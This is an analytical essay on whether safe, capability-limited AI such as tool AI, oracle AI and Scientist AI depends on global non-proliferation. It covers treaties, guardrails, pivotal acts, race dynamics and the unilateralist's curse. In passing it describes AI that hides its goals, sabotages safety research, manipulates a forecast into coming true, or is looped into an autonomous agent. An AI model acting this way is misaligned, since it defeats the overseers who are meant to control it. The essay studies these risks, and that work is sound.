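# Does Safe but Limited AI Depend on Global Non-Proliferation?

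## The difference between a safe system and a safe world

Capability-limited AI is AI whose developers deliberately limit its goals, means of acting, breadth or power to make it safer. Researchers have discussed such systems since at least 2011, under names like "tool AI" and "oracle AI", mostly as an alternative to autonomous machines that pursue objectives in the world. A standing objection is that a limit protects people only from the system that has it, and that somebody else will build a system without one. On this view, limited AI depends on non-proliferation, which means keeping a capability, or the means to build it, from actors who do not yet have it.

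Suppose a laboratory builds an AI that only answers questions. It has no internet connection, sends no messages and controls no equipment. A person reads its answers and decides what to do. The laboratory has solved every technical problem, so the answers are honest and the AI has no hidden aims. A year later, a less careful rival finishes an autonomous superintelligence, an AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks and makes and carries out plans by itself. This second AI pursues an aim that nobody intended. If a catastrophe follows, it will harm the first laboratory's users along with everyone else, even though nothing has gone wrong with the AI they use.

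The careful laboratory achieved single-system safety, which means that one particular AI will not itself cause catastrophe, whatever other AIs do. Its rival built an unconstrained system, an advanced AI without such limits that is typically general, highly capable and able to act by itself. AI safety terms usually describe one system at a time. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). This definition is broader than single-system safety because it includes misuse, such as a poisoner getting help from an AI that honestly answers questions. But it still applies to one system, which could meet the definition no matter how many dangerous systems existed elsewhere.

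### Where the limit sits

A limit on goals means the system pursues no outcome in the world. For example, it may estimate how likely an event is without preferring that it happen.

Limiting an AI's means of acting restricts what happens to the results of its reasoning, but not the reasoning itself. Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the phrase "tool AI", described the difference between a tool and an agent as two short programs, which Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) reproduces. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. The tool then shows the user that action with a summary of the calculation, whereas the agent carries it out. An oracle can only answer questions, unlike an agent that, as Steve Byrnes puts it in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019), might also send emails or control actuators.

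Developers can separately limit a system's breadth, meaning the range of tasks it can do. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, plays better than any human, chooses its own moves and has the objective of winning, but it threatens nobody because it can only play Go. Finally, developers can limit raw capability by building a small model or stopping at an agreed level of performance.

Published classifications of AI systems use different properties. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses four dimensions: autonomy (the capacity to act without outside direction), efficacy, goal complexity and generality. It applies them to AlphaGo, a Waymo self-driving car and two chatbots, one of which has access to tools. The self-driving car shows that a system can rank high on one dimension and low on another, since it acts in the physical world without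 a driver but can do almost nothing else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness together. The "Scientist AI" it proposes would therefore keep its general intelligence but have no goals and very little ability to act. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre draws the line at systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high capability. Aguirre counts any system that lacks one of these as a tool, but cautions that a system with two of them needs much more careful handling and that a tool can still be dangerous in the way a chainsaw is.

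Some of these limits are easier for someone else to remove than others. Bengio and colleagues explain in the paper on agents that one could turn a question-answerer into an agent by feeding its own answers and fresh observations back to it as part of the next question. The loop becomes an agent if it repeats often enough and somebody or something carries out the answers. Nobody can do this with AlphaGo, so a person who wanted a general agent would have to train a different program.

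### Three claims in one word

People who call non-proliferation a precondition of limited AI may mean any of the following:

- The safety claim: the limited system is itself safe only if others refrain from building unconstrained ones.
- The catastrophe claim: the world avoids catastrophe only if others refrain.
- The competition claim: developers will build the limited system, and users will keep it, only if others refrain, because it would otherwise lose to stronger rivals.

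A limited AI's own safety usually does not depend on non-proliferation. Single-system safety is by definition independent of what other developers build, and in the two-laboratory case the rival's work changes nothing inside the question-answerer. The exceptions are systems whose limits other people can alter. Bengio and colleagues accept that hostile actors might turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent, and think that regulations and treaties can reduce this risk but not remove it. The danger then comes from a modified copy, so it is debatable whether the original was ever unsafe, but a developer who publishes the original has some responsibility for how hard it is to modify. A hostile superintelligence could presumably also break into the careful laboratory's servers and use the question-answerer, though the question-answerer would then be a small part of the danger.

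The real dispute concerns catastrophe and competition.

Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) offers a simple picture for thinking about the catastrophe claim. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, gives each developer a "capability frontier", the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a "safety range", the most powerful AI it could build safely. In this picture, a developer stays out of danger by keeping its frontier within its range, but its caution does not hold back other developers' frontiers. His later essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* uses the same point to separate individual from collective restraint. A company that drops out of the race can still publish safety research, which helps a little, but the companies that remain still pose the risk that made it leave.

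A government could limit every AI laboratory on its own territory and still be exposed to harm from a laboratory abroad. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, argues that international agreements are preferable to domestic law partly because no jurisdiction can contain the harms of AI.

The reasoning behind the catastrophe claim is sound as far as it goes, but the word "only" is contentious. Even if others try to build unconstrained superintelligence, the world could still avoid catastrophe if a rival's machine turned out to be harmless, if defenders (perhaps with the help of limited AI) contained it, or if such a machine proved so hard to build that nobody succeeded for a very long time. Anyone who rejects the claim has to rely on at least one of these possibilities. Restraint by others would also not be enough to make the world safe, because people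 might deliberately use a question-answerer to cause harm.

The catastrophe claim is separate from the complaint that nobody knows how to build a safe and very powerful question-answerer. Byrnes set that technical complaint aside and argued that the problem of other developers is not peculiar to limited AI. On this argument, whatever safe design people find, someone will be tempted to build a more powerful and less safe variant, so society must at some stage coordinate on not building it, and might as well do so at the oracle stage. Byrnes added a note in 2022 calling the post old, partly wrong and no longer representative of the author's thinking. The observation about temptation still seems right, so critics who object that limited AI depends on other developers bear some of the burden of naming an alternative that doesn't. One candidate is a safe system strong enough to stop all the others,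 which raises problems of its own.

The competition claim rests more on economics than on danger. Gwern gives two reasons why tools lose to agents. The more familiar one is speed. If human checking takes up a share h of the time that each decision needs, even an infinitely fast machine can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. If a human accounts for half the delay in a trading system, for instance, no improvement in the algorithm can more than double the system's speed, while a competitor who removes the human does not have this limit. The second reason is that agents should also think better. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to look something up will learn more from the same resources than one that cannot. Gwern offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act,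 which makes it a tool.

The proof is valid given Gwern's own proviso, that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. But it shows only that the gap is not negative, and the size of the gap in a given trade is an empirical matter. Gwern allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to persist. Companies' behaviour fits that expectation. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, laboratories try to make their AIs agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. But Aguirre points out that some of the most capable systems, such as those that recognise speech, make scientific predictions or play games, are narrow and flourish anyway. Agents may well take over general office work while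 many specialised tools remain in use.

Carlsmith notes that developers may also take greater risks because they fear the power or market advantage that another developer would gain. When competitors progressively cut safety precautions to get ahead, the result is usually called a race to the bottom. Rules could reverse this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if breaking an enforceable agreement leaves a developer worse off than obeying it, cautious developers have the competitive advantage.

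Either of the two disputed claims could be true without the other. If agents outsold question-answerers in every market but harmed nobody, the competition claim would be true and the catastrophe claim false. The reverse would be true if limited AI dominated the market but one group that cared about neither profit nor safety used a remote data centre to build an unconstrained system that caused a catastrophe. The distinction affects who would have to be restrained. Restraining the main commercial and military competitors of limited AI would probably be enough to keep it in use, since a small clandestine project takes away no customers. Averting catastrophe would also require restraining the clandestine project.

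### How others come to have the capability

How hard that would be depends partly on how people acquire advanced AI. A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers set these through training, in which the model processes examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. According to the safety report by Bengio and colleagues, the first and most computationally intensive stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

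Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For example, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP if they ran for 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed. Training compute appeals to regulators because it depends on physical things, chips and time, that a developer needs in large amounts. It is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, and it has been getting worse. The same report finds that improvements increasingly come from refinements after pre-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer.

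Someone can get a capable model without paying for all this. Some developers publish open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. Any limits on the model then last only as long as each user wants them to, and no one can recall the copies. Aguirre observes that users can remove most safety measures from an open model, and generally do. Another way is distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" so that the student gains much of the teacher's skill without the work that produced it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used the outputs of its reasoning model R1 to refine another model, DeepSeek-V3, for a reported cost of about $10,000. That sum covers only the copying of one ability that was expensive to develop, and leaves out V3's own pre-training.

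### Non-proliferation, moratorium and arms control

The term "non-proliferation" is often used for three kinds of restraint. In the strict sense, it means stopping those who lack a capability from acquiring it. A moratorium is a halt that binds everyone, including those already at the frontier. Under arms control, actors keep a capability they already have but accept limits on its amount, type or use. All three need some form of verification, so that parties to an agreement can check that the others comply. Carlsmith lists treaties, international inspection bodies and export controls among existing instruments. Export controls best fit the strict sense of non-proliferation, because the states that impose them restrict other states' access to goods they keep themselves.

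A moratorium need not stop all AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that would limit the scale of training but leave today's safe applications in use. Carlsmith mentions a possible moratorium on autonomous general agents that would spare more tool-like systems. In that sense, limited AI and a moratorium on unconstrained AI fit well together.

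Non-proliferation and a moratorium would currently have the same effect on superintelligence, because nobody has built it and a rule that withholds it from everyone who lacks it therefore binds every developer. The two policies differ for things some actors already have, including advanced chips, training methods and the strongest existing models, and they would differ for superintelligence once somebody built it. If the rival laboratory had built it before the rule took effect, strict non-proliferation would stop a third laboratory from building it too but would leave the rival's system running.

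## What proposals for limited AI say about other developers

Researchers who propose limited AI rarely claim that their own systems will be safe only if other developers hold back. When they ask for restraint, they mostly want to prevent a catastrophe that someone else's AI might cause, or to ease the competition that pushes everyone towards building agents. Anthony Aguirre, who calls limited systems "Tool AI", includes restraint by other developers in his proposal. Yoshua Bengio's group, which proposes Scientist AI, also asks for restraint but prepares for the possibility that others won't hold back.

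### The safety of the system itself

Scientist AI is meant to keep intelligence while restricting the other two ingredients of dangerous agency, affordances and goal-directedness. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues call the three "pillars of agency" and treat each as a matter of degree. Intelligence is knowledge together with the ability to learn and reason. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is awake but paralysed, has no affordances, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs and only learns to match its data has no preference, but it would gain one if its makers gave one category double weight.

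Bengio and colleagues say that removing any one pillar would avert most kinds of loss of control. They restrict two so that some protection remains if either measure turns out to be incomplete.

The intelligence that remains has two parts. A world model proposes theories of cause and effect that would explain the observed data. It weights each theory T by how well T predicts the data D and by how short T is:

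P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2<sup>−length of T in bits</sup>

Ten extra bits therefore divide a theory's starting weight by 1,024. Bengio and colleagues count on this to suppress theories with a hidden agent inside them, since an agent with goals takes extra bits to describe. The second part, the inference machine, receives a question X and estimates the probability of an answer Y by averaging over the theories:

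P(Y | X, D) = Σ<sub>T</sub> P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and a new pesticide has a 60 per cent chance of poisoning a river on one theory and no chance on the other. The inference machine should output 30 per cent. An ordinary neural network might use only the theory on which the pesticide is harmless and output zero. Nobody can add up the predictions of every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the sum. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, which would make a larger Scientist AI safer.

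In July 2026 LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, published a formal safety case for one component of the design, the Predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes a system that assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. Its training data distinguish "someone wrote that X" from "X", so that it learns to explain what people write without imitating them. Its training also never rewards it for the effects of its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger of a forecaster making its own prediction come true with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to forecast the result correctly. The player can predict that Brazil will lose, and then lose on purpose. Because the Predictor's training ignores the effects of its forecasts, it gives the Predictor no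 reason to learn to do this.

Ordinary software around the Predictor controls which answers are released. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much an answer would raise the chance of a harm the designers have specified, compared with giving no answer. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would, and a 30 per cent chance that releasing that figure will lead to harm. The software then withholds the answer.

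The central theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor in spite of all this:

Pr(dangerous) ≤ C × R

When untrained, randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by approximate training score, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

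Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many errors in the same direction. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harm occurs only if it approves 100 bad replies to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10<sup>20,000</sup> would make all 10,000. They give this figure only as an illustration of scale, since real errors may not be independent.

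The theorem follows by simple algebra if C exists, so the case depends mainly on the claim that C and R are small. Nobody can compute either number in practice. Experiments could show that R is too large, but not that it is small enough. LawZero has also specified what converting raw text into training data must achieve, but has not supplied a finished method. These gaps are all technical, and a treaty would not close them.

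The definition of "dangerous" shows how completely the safety case leaves other developers out. For a harmful event H, a Predictor's excess risk is:

a = max{0, logit P(H | the Predictor gives its vetted answers) − logit P(H | it never answers)}, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

A Predictor is dangerous if *a* exceeds a threshold that the designers choose. If a rival's project gives the world a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe whether or not anyone uses the Predictor, the two terms are equal, *a* is zero and the Predictor counts as safe. If the Predictor's answers raised the chance to 25 per cent, *a* would be about 0.29. Bengio and colleagues themselves point out that no Predictor is dangerous with respect to an event it cannot influence, so the definition formalises single-system safety.

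The comparison with silence assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. The paper acknowledges this limitation and says that situations where abstaining carries its own risk need a separate analysis. Defence against a rival's AI could easily be such a situation, because defenders might need the answer that the software withholds.

The safety case doesn't cover misuse, hostile queries, honest mistakes, agents built on top of the Predictor, or groups of interacting Predictors. The accompanying press release, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), repeats several of these exclusions and adds that LawZero is now researching agentic extensions. The limit on agency therefore applies only to the Predictor as a component, and the system that LawZero eventually builds around it may well be an agent.

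Two older lines of work also focus on one machine. The first is oracle AI, which Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed in 2012. Bengio and colleagues describe their design as close to it, but say that earlier researchers tried to contain a finished superintelligence, whereas LawZero would train the AI in isolation so that it is unlikely to develop preferences. The second is "guaranteed safe AI", a programme associated with David Dalrymple and others, which seeks mathematical proofs that a system has certain properties. *Keep the Future Human* gives the example of a proof that a human can shut the system down. Such proofs are feasible today for short programs and simple properties. Both approaches apply only to the system they are used on, so neither would contain another laboratory's AI or give it an off-switch.

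### Avoiding catastrophe

Bengio and colleagues rely more on outside measures to prevent misuse than to make the system itself safe. In the 2025 paper, they warn that someone could use a Scientist AI to design bioweapons or write propaganda tailored to swing an election. Someone could also turn it into an agent, deliberately or by accident, through the loop of questions and answers described earlier. They propose having another copy of the Scientist AI check questions and answers for risk. But they stress that technical solutions alone cannot deal with any of these dangers, and they also call for legislation, legal incentives and international treaties.

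Those rules would restrain people who use or copy a Scientist AI. Developers who build something quite different are a harder case, and the proposal has two answers to them. One is to offer Scientist AI as a guardrail, a check on another AI's actions before they take effect. It would work in three steps:

1. The world model lists the plausible readings of a safety rule, such as "do not harm the public".
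2. The inference machine estimates the probability that a proposed action breaks the rule on at least one of those readings.
3. If the probability is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action.

A guardrail would restrict other developers less than a ban, because they could still build agents. But they would have to install it, and the developers who most need one are probably the least likely to want it. A law could make guardrails compulsory, but like a ban, it would have to be enforced everywhere. Bengio and colleagues also say the guardrail must be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards. A Scientist AI that fell behind the frontier could therefore still help a chemist, but it could no longer serve as a guardrail for the strongest agents. Even a guardrail that kept up might not be enough against an agent that hides its goals, a problem on which Bengio and colleagues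 call for more research.

The other answer applies if restraint fails. Because treaties cannot entirely remove the risk of a rogue system, Bengio and colleagues write that a safe agentic superintelligence may be necessary to defend humanity. They would use Scientist AI to research whether anyone can build one safely, and how, since an untrusted agent might sabotage that work. Their proposal therefore leaves room for a superhuman agent, although it begins by rejecting them. This makes sense as a contingency plan, but it also implies that a world with only non-agentic AI might have no adequate response to a rogue agent.

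Tool AI has the opposite emphasis. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes it as AI that enhances human abilities under guaranteed control, built from narrow systems and general systems of roughly human level. Even a highly capable oracle qualifies if it cannot act by itself, because it does not combine all three of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre also envisages combining such systems into larger ones that are general and very capable, where no single part comes close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and people can follow how the parts interact.

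Aguirre uses "full AGI" to mean a system inside the intersection that can autonomously do roughly all human intellectual work at or above expert level. The essay's central image is a set of "gates" to AGI and superintelligence that humanity should keep closed. Aguirre combines building tools with closing the gates because he believes that nobody can control a superintelligence, including the country or company that makes it, so the harm would reach even people who had used only tools. National law cannot contain the problem, since a developer can usually avoid a local ban by moving.

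Aguirre therefore wants hard worldwide limits on the computation that AI systems may use. To get there, at least the United States and China would each first have to decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence. They and others would then make an agreement, with strong verification, to assure one another that nobody was cheating. Aguirre notes that major powers have rarely been stopped from developing a technology they strongly want, but have sometimes chosen not to develop one, such as armies of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers. On this account non-proliferation is not enough by itself, because the strongest states have to want the limit before a treaty can maintain it.

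In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre also writes that many companies already build tools and should continue, and that they are "implicitly assuming the Gates to AGI and superintelligence will be closed". This is doubtful as a description of what the companies believe. A company that makes speech-recognition software may have no opinion about superintelligence, or may expect it and hope to earn a good return first. Aguirre's premises do imply that the gates must be closed if tools are to remain useful to people in the long run, but someone who thought that superintelligence would be controllable, or could not exist, would have no reason to accept that conclusion.

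The closed gates amount to a moratorium, but Aguirre adds a restriction closer to strict non-proliferation. A powerful tool with open weights could give a malicious person the equivalent of a loyal team of chemists. Aguirre therefore calls for strong limits on which systems developers may release to the public, similar to the secrecy around nuclear and explosive technology. In March 2025, Aguirre judged that with such limits in place, tools were "probably manageable", at least while they stayed comparable to the best systems at the time. The best systems have advanced a long way since then.

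Aguirre accepts that humanity may eventually choose to lift these limits and build more powerful and independent systems, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely. Until then, he expects people to lose surprisingly little, though some cures would take longer to arrive.

### Staying in the race

Both proposals strongly support the competition claim, that developers will keep to limited AI only if their rivals do. Bengio and colleagues describe companies competing for enormous profits and states competing for military supremacy. They argue that this rivalry speeds up AI development and favours more autonomous, and so more dangerous, systems. They see global coordination as the only solution. Aguirre likewise thinks it very difficult for any party to stop alone, so governments would have to stop companies and would themselves need agreements in order to stop.

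Limited AI could also help bring about the restraint it needs. Bengio and colleagues hope that if people can obtain many of AI's benefits safely, it may be easier to agree on global rules against the most acute risks.

For example, suppose two developers each choose whether to race towards superhuman agents or hold back. If both hold back, each values the outcome at 3. If only one races, it values the outcome at 4 and the other values it at 0. If both race, each values the outcome at 1. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other developer does, so both race and each ends up with 1.

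If limited AI now also provides new medicines and other benefits to developers that hold back, each developer gets 5 when both do so. A developer that races alone still gets about 4, because its agents would have delivered most of those benefits anyway. Holding back is therefore the best response to a rival that holds back, but racing is still the best response to a rival that races, because it yields 1 rather than 0. Two developers can keep getting 5 if they trust each other to hold back, but will race without that trust.

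Good limited AI could thus change a game in which developers always do better by racing into one in which they do better by holding back, if each is sure the others will too. Aguirre's agreement therefore has to assure each party that its rivals are holding back. These payoffs are invented, and if racing alone were worth 10, no plausible set of medicines would make restraint the better choice.

Aguirre would change the same game by persuading the players that racing alone is worth very little. He argues that an AI race between the United States and China only determines "which nation superintelligence gets first", because superintelligence would absorb power rather than grant it. A government that believed this would see no benefit in racing, but it would still have reason to fear a rival that did not believe it.

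LawZero claims in its press release that its design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, meaning that the honesty that makes the Predictor accurate also makes dangerous deception unlikely. This claim does not resolve the competition problem, because it compares one predictor with another. Customers who can choose between a predictor and an agent that completes the task will want to know what they lose by doing without the agent, and neither the safety case nor the press release measures that loss.

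The clearest comparison of what different plans require of competitors dates from 2019, when the computer engineer Wei Dai set out five "success stories", ways in which AI safety research might lead to a good outcome. Dai rated each story on several scales and called some of the ratings subjective. Four of the scales bear on other developers:

| Success story | What happens | Capability lead needed over competing AIs | Can the AI be weaker for safety's sake? | Assumes strong global coordination? | Assumes that only a few people have access? |
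|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | A superhuman AI takes over the world and runs it according to human values | High | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pivotal Tool | An oracle or task-performing AI carries out one decisive act and then waits | High | Yes | No | Yes |
| Corrigible Contender | An AI follows its users' wishes and competes with other AIs | None | No | No | No |
| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Limited AI makes life better while world powers hold back stronger AI | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
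| Research Assistant | AI helps a leading project to extend its lead | Low | Some | No | Yes |

Only the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver assumes strong coordination, and the neighbouring columns show why. It has no lead over dangerous competitors and accepts being weaker, so something else has to hold them back. In Dai's story, an agreement among world powers does this and gives safety research more time. The Sovereign Singleton and the Pivotal Tool are far ahead of their competitors and prevent any from catching up. The Corrigible Contender matches its competitors, so it cannot give up any capability for safety. The Research Assistant starts with a small lead and tries to enlarge it so that one of the other stories can follow. Tool AI and Scientist AI would best fit the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver's row if they came without a large lead.

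Dai rated the Pivotal Tool and the Research Assistant low on autonomy as well, so limited AI does not always assume a treaty. The Pivotal Tool still involves non-proliferation, however. Its decisive act might be to disable every rival project's hardware, in which case its owners would impose the restraint that a treaty would have established by consent. The last column also shows that every story except the Corrigible Contender assumes that few people can use the safe AI itself. This is a more modest form of non-proliferation, similar to Aguirre's limits on public release.

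Commenters disputed parts of the comparison. Dai credited the interim story to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah and asked whether Shah's version also included strong coordination. Shah left this open, saying that the world might not need much coordination if the helpful AI gave up no competitiveness, but that strong coordination would be essential if powerful unaligned AI proved very easy to build. This is a fair correction to the "Yes" in the table. It makes the need for non-proliferation depend on how much capability the limits remove and how easily others can build a dangerous system.

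Another dispute concerned the Pivotal Tool, which Dai had also rated as relying heavily on the good judgement of the humans in charge. David Krueger, an AI researcher, thought the reliance was low because he imagined highly competent and careful developers who would use the tool to shut down unsafe projects with as little disruption as possible. Dai replied that careful owners make a failure less likely but leave the plan just as dependent on them. Another commenter suggested that the world would be much safer after the decisive act. Dai was unsure, because an extremely powerful AI that obeys human commands would then exist, many people and governments would want to get hold of it, and its owners' unilateral action would have destabilised international politics.

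## The argument that one safe system is not enough

The story of the careful laboratory and its rival generalises into an argument against relying on any kind of capability-limited AI:

1. Other developers will become able to build an unconstrained system.
2. At least one of them will build it unless something prevents them.
3. One such system could do irreversible harm to everyone.
4. The limited system cannot prevent this.
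5. Therefore, safety requires preventing the other developers by other means.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave this argument its classic statement in "AGI Ruin", a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster that he posted in 2022. Point 4 covers the first two premises. GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so Yudkowsky expects that two years after one actor becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to as well. In point 5, he argues that developers can't just build something weak, and therefore harmless, and "declare victory", because more actors will later be able to build something stronger and one of them will. He calls this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff and compares such an AI to a sponge, which is very safe but does not stop a careless rival (his stock example is Facebook's AI laboratory) from destroying the world six months later.

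In point 6, Yudkowsky concludes that a safe AI has to be able to carry out a pivotal act, a single large action that prevents everyone else from building a catastrophic system. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, which he says slightly overstates the power required and is not a plan. In point 7, he denies that any AI weak enough to be harmless could carry out such an act. This is the broadest form of premise 4, and it leaves out the possibility that many modest defences might be enough without a pivotal act.

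Point 4 also undermines the argument's own conclusion. Yudkowsky writes that if all the powerful actors refrained together, they would only delay the deadline, because actors with less and less computing power would eventually be able to build the system. Lifting the deadline would require progress in both hardware and software to stop completely worldwide. Someone who accepts the whole list therefore has little reason to trust an ordinary non-proliferation agreement, although MIRI researchers have since drafted the agreement to halt superintelligence mentioned earlier. But a delay of twenty years, for example, could help a great deal if researchers used it to learn how to build safe systems.

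The argument also works if its premises are treated as probabilities rather than certainties. Suppose there is a 41 per cent chance that somebody builds an unconstrained system in a given year, a 50 per cent chance that such a system would try to do irreversible harm to everyone and be capable of it, and an 80 per cent chance that defences would then fail. The yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.41 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 16 per cent. Halving any of the three numbers halves the risk, so critics can weaken the argument by showing that several premises are less likely than they look, even if they can't refute any of them outright.

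### Adding up the developers

The 41 per cent comes from a simple calculation that gives premise 2 much of its force. Suppose five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of building the dangerous system in a given year, independently of one another. If p is each developer's chance and n is their number, the chance that at least one of them builds it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 41 per cent

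If one of the five developers switches to a limited design, the chance that anyone builds the system in a given year falls from 41 to 34 per cent. The drop is seven percentage points and not ten because, in some of the years when this developer would have built the system, another would have built it too. Over five years, the benefit shrinks to five points, since the chance is 93 per cent with five developers and 88 per cent with four. With twenty developers, the chance in a single year is 88 per cent.

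Real developers differ in how reckless they are, and those who choose a limited design were probably among the least likely to cause a disaster. If the careful developer's chance of causing one was 2 per cent and the other four had a 12 per cent chance each, the chance of at least one disaster would again be 41 per cent, and the careful developer's switch to a limited design would lower it only to 40 per cent.

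Independence is a doubtful assumption too. If all five developers are waiting for the same discovery and would use it as soon as it came, the yearly risk is 10 per cent rather than 41 per cent, but one developer's restraint does nothing to reduce it. Suppose instead that there is a 50 per cent chance each year that the system can be built, and that each developer then has a 20 per cent chance of building it. Each developer's overall chance is still 10 per cent, but the chance that at least one of them builds it is 34 per cent with five developers and 30 per cent with four. Correlation therefore makes it less likely that somebody will build the system soon, and reduces the effect of one developer's restraint.

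The careful developer's switch can also affect its rivals. If its engineers and customers move to them, and this raises each rival's chance from 10 to 12.3 per cent, the total returns to 41 per cent, its level before the switch.

The total chance is much lower if other developers copy the safe design. It falls to 19 per cent if two of the other four do so, and to 10 per cent if three do. If all five adopt only enough of the design to cut their chances from 10 to 2 per cent each, the total is just under 10 per cent. The first developer may therefore do more good by setting an example than by restraining itself.

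LawZero is relying on other developers to follow its example. In an interview recorded in April 2026 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Yoshua Bengio said that LawZero can afford a proof of concept, which it hopes will persuade companies to pay for full-scale versions. But nearly every developer would have to adopt the safe design. If fifteen out of twenty did, the remaining five would bring the risk back to 41 per cent.

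### Honest mistakes

A developer can build a dangerous system without being greedy or reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied groups in which any member can take some step alone. All the members want only the common good, and each honestly estimates how much the step would help or harm it. The step happens if even one estimate is positive, so the group acts on its most optimistic estimate. The larger the group, the further that estimate tends to be above the truth. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

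In their model, the step has a true value V, and each of N members sees V plus a random error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the chance that somebody takes the step is:

P = 1 − F(−V)<sup>N</sup>

Suppose V is −1, so the step is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single member has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the step to be good. The chance that at least one member makes this mistake and takes the step is about 50 per cent in a group of four and 97 per cent in a group of twenty. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but one person misjudging the consequences was enough.

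The equivalent step in AI is building an unconstrained system. The curse implies that convincing most developers of the danger is not enough if one sincere optimist remains. AI developers differ from the members of the model in two ways. They read much of the same research, so their errors are correlated and twenty developers may behave more like five independent ones, which weakens the curse. But they are probably also more optimistic than average, which strengthens it. Bostrom and colleagues observe that people who judge a project harmful may never acquire the ability to carry it out. A leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few people become able to build one unless they already think it is a good idea.

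The unilateralist's curse affects only people who act on their own estimates without allowing for it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that many people wrongly think the curse applies to all agents. Bostrom and colleagues agree that a sufficiently rational group member would estimate a step's value on the assumption that everyone else has judged it harmful. In one version of their model, each member of a pair should act only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and each member of a group of four only if it is above 1. Members can discount their estimates this way without talking to each other. But the remedy requires every developer to do so, and the developer most likely to cause a disaster may be the least inclined to.

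Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends unilateral action more broadly. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, and that a rule of deferring to the majority would probably have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers. But they suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier generations may have deferred too much to authority for other reasons. The record of mavericks is also a poor guide to superintelligence because the world survived their mistakes and, if premise 3 is true, might not survive one involving superintelligence.

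Groups have sometimes avoided the unilateralist's curse by deciding together. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the pause held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975. But a treaty that needs every party's consent has the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic party can block it even if all of them want the common good.

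### Racing to be first

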